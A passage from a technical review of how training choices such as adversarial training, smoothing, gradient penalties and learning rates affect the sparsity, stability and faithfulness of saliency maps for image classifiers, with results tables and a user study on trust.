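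Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the explanation. As they strengthened the training, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while sensitivity to realistic changes stayed roughly constant. With even stronger training, sensitivity to realistic changes fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate strengths, but "natural" here means similar to the gradients of an image-generating model, which is not a test of faithfulness.

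A separate argument explains why the maps become sparse. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the largest possible change in the logit is about

ε · Σᵢ |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Training against such attacks therefore acts like a penalty on the sum of absolute gradients, which favours gradients with many zeros. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* proves a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks and a method closely related to adversarial training, in the limit of many neurons, many examples and tiny attacks.

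Sparsity of this kind changes the evidence the network uses. Suppose the pixels are always in the ratio 2 to 1, so the weights a and b must satisfy 2a + b = 2 to fit the data. A penalty on squared weights gives (0.8, 0.4), which uses both pixels. A penalty on absolute weights gives (1, 0), which uses only the first. Each map correctly describes its own network.

### Adding feature-map smoothing

Adversarial training has clear drawbacks. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks that also blur an early feature map. The blurring block applies a Gaussian filter to each channel, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original feature map.

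Each cell below gives the values for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing. The Gini index measures sparsity. Output instability compares the change in the map with the change in the logits, and lower is better. Faithfulness is the ROAD deletion score, and higher is better.

| | Accuracy (%) | Gini index, gradient | Output instability, gradient | Faithfulness, gradient | Faithfulness, IG |
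|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 → 79.9 → 80.3 | 0.54 → 0.74 → 0.73 | 11.03 → 13.12 → 11.77 | 0.22 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.32 → 0.31 → 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 → 80.5 → 80.8 | 0.49 → 0.68 → 0.67 | 2.33 → 2.55 → 2.54 | 0.20 → 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.42 → 0.49 → 0.49 |
| Imagenette | 96.3 → 70.8 → 66.6 | 0.51 → 0.53 → 0.54 | 2.74 → 2.88 → 2.77 | 0.13 → 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.33 → 0.40 → 0.38 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and made them more stable under image noise. It also increased output instability, which smoothing only partly reversed. However, the output instability measure divides by the change in the logits, which adversarial training is designed to keep small, so the score can rise even if the maps change no more than before.

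IG scored higher on faithfulness after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette but not on Fashion-MNIST, where smoothing lowered its score further. These are raw deletion scores from different networks, so even the gains are weak evidence that the explanations became more faithful.

Training this way also takes much more computation. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the researchers took 40 steps to search for each altered image, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so one training update needs about 41 times as many passes as usual.

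### Gradient penalties and learning rates

Penalizing the gradient directly avoids the search for altered images, but training then has to differentiate the gradient itself. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared such a penalty with several alternatives on Imagenette. They measured how far an attacker could change the gradient map's direction by slightly altering the image. Their score is 0 if the direction cannot change and about 2 if it can reverse.

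| Training | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, sensitivity | ViT-B/16, accuracy | ViT-B/16, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

The penalty made training about four times slower, while a larger learning rate added almost no training time. A larger learning rate keeps training from settling in sharp minima. Near a minimum where the loss is ½hw², a step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηh)w, which is closer to the minimum only if the curvature h is below 2/η. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under idealized assumptions, that lower curvature with respect to the weights also means lower curvature with respect to the image.

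The accuracy gains from both the penalty and the larger learning rate could be partly due to a poorly tuned baseline. The ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 77%, while Bhusal and colleagues' smaller ordinary network reached 96.3% on the same dataset.

All these training methods address noise, but they do not make gradient×input complete. A stable gradient can still be near zero for an important input if the output is flat around that input's current value. The improvements also often failed to carry over to maps built from softmax attention weights. Replacing softmax with unnormalized attention restored the improvements, but pretrained transformer weights can then no longer be used.

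### Does the new network explain the old one?

An auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use cannot replace it with one that is easier to explain, because the new network may make different predictions. On Imagenette, the ordinary network had an accuracy of 96.3% and the adversarially trained one 70.8%, so for at least 25.5% of the images, only the ordinary network was correct. Equal accuracy would not make the replacement suitable either, since networks with the weights (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0) can agree on every real image and still use different pixels.

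The objection does not apply to a team that is still choosing which network to deploy, because if the team deploys the retrained network, its explanations describe the system that makes the decisions. The team then has to decide whether better explanations justify the loss of accuracy, which is about one or two points for most B-cos networks but 10 to 30 points for the adversarially trained networks of Bhusal and colleagues.

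For an existing network, changing only the backward pass is safer. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* softens the ReLUs in that pass and replaces the gradient with the linear map that the network applies to the current image. On three pretrained ImageNet networks, this method improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons covering faithfulness, stability and localization. The altered signal can still misrepresent the original network, but researchers can test it on that network directly.

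### Tidy maps that people like

Training can also make maps more appealing without making them more faithful. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate gradient maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 from 1 to 5.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
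| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Trust rose by half even though the adversarially trained networks were about ten points less accurate on both datasets. The faithfulness of the gradient maps changed by at most 0.04. The students could judge whether a map looked sensible but could not see which pixels the network used.

Even when the explanation is built into the prediction, the map can leave out evidence the network relies on. Suppose a PiNet gives a boat's pixels a large coefficient only when there is water in the photograph. The map highlights the boat and its terms add up to the logit, but removing the water would reduce the logit to zero. Lobet and Chiaromonte describe the same risk with a map that highlights a cat because the network has seen a litter box. Training on hand-drawn maps could make this problem harder to detect. With only 25 such maps, their PiNets located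 triangles almost perfectly. Lobet and Chiaromonte warn that people with conflicting interests could use this kind of supervision to bias explanations.

A cleaner map can nevertheless reflect a real change in the network. Srinivas and colleagues added an irrelevant letter "A" to images of digits, then put noise on either the digit or the letter. The ordinary network already reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the adversarially trained network. A map that fades the letter is therefore accurate in this case. The same kind of test would expose the PiNet that depends on water, by replacing the water that its map leaves blank and checking whether the logit changes.
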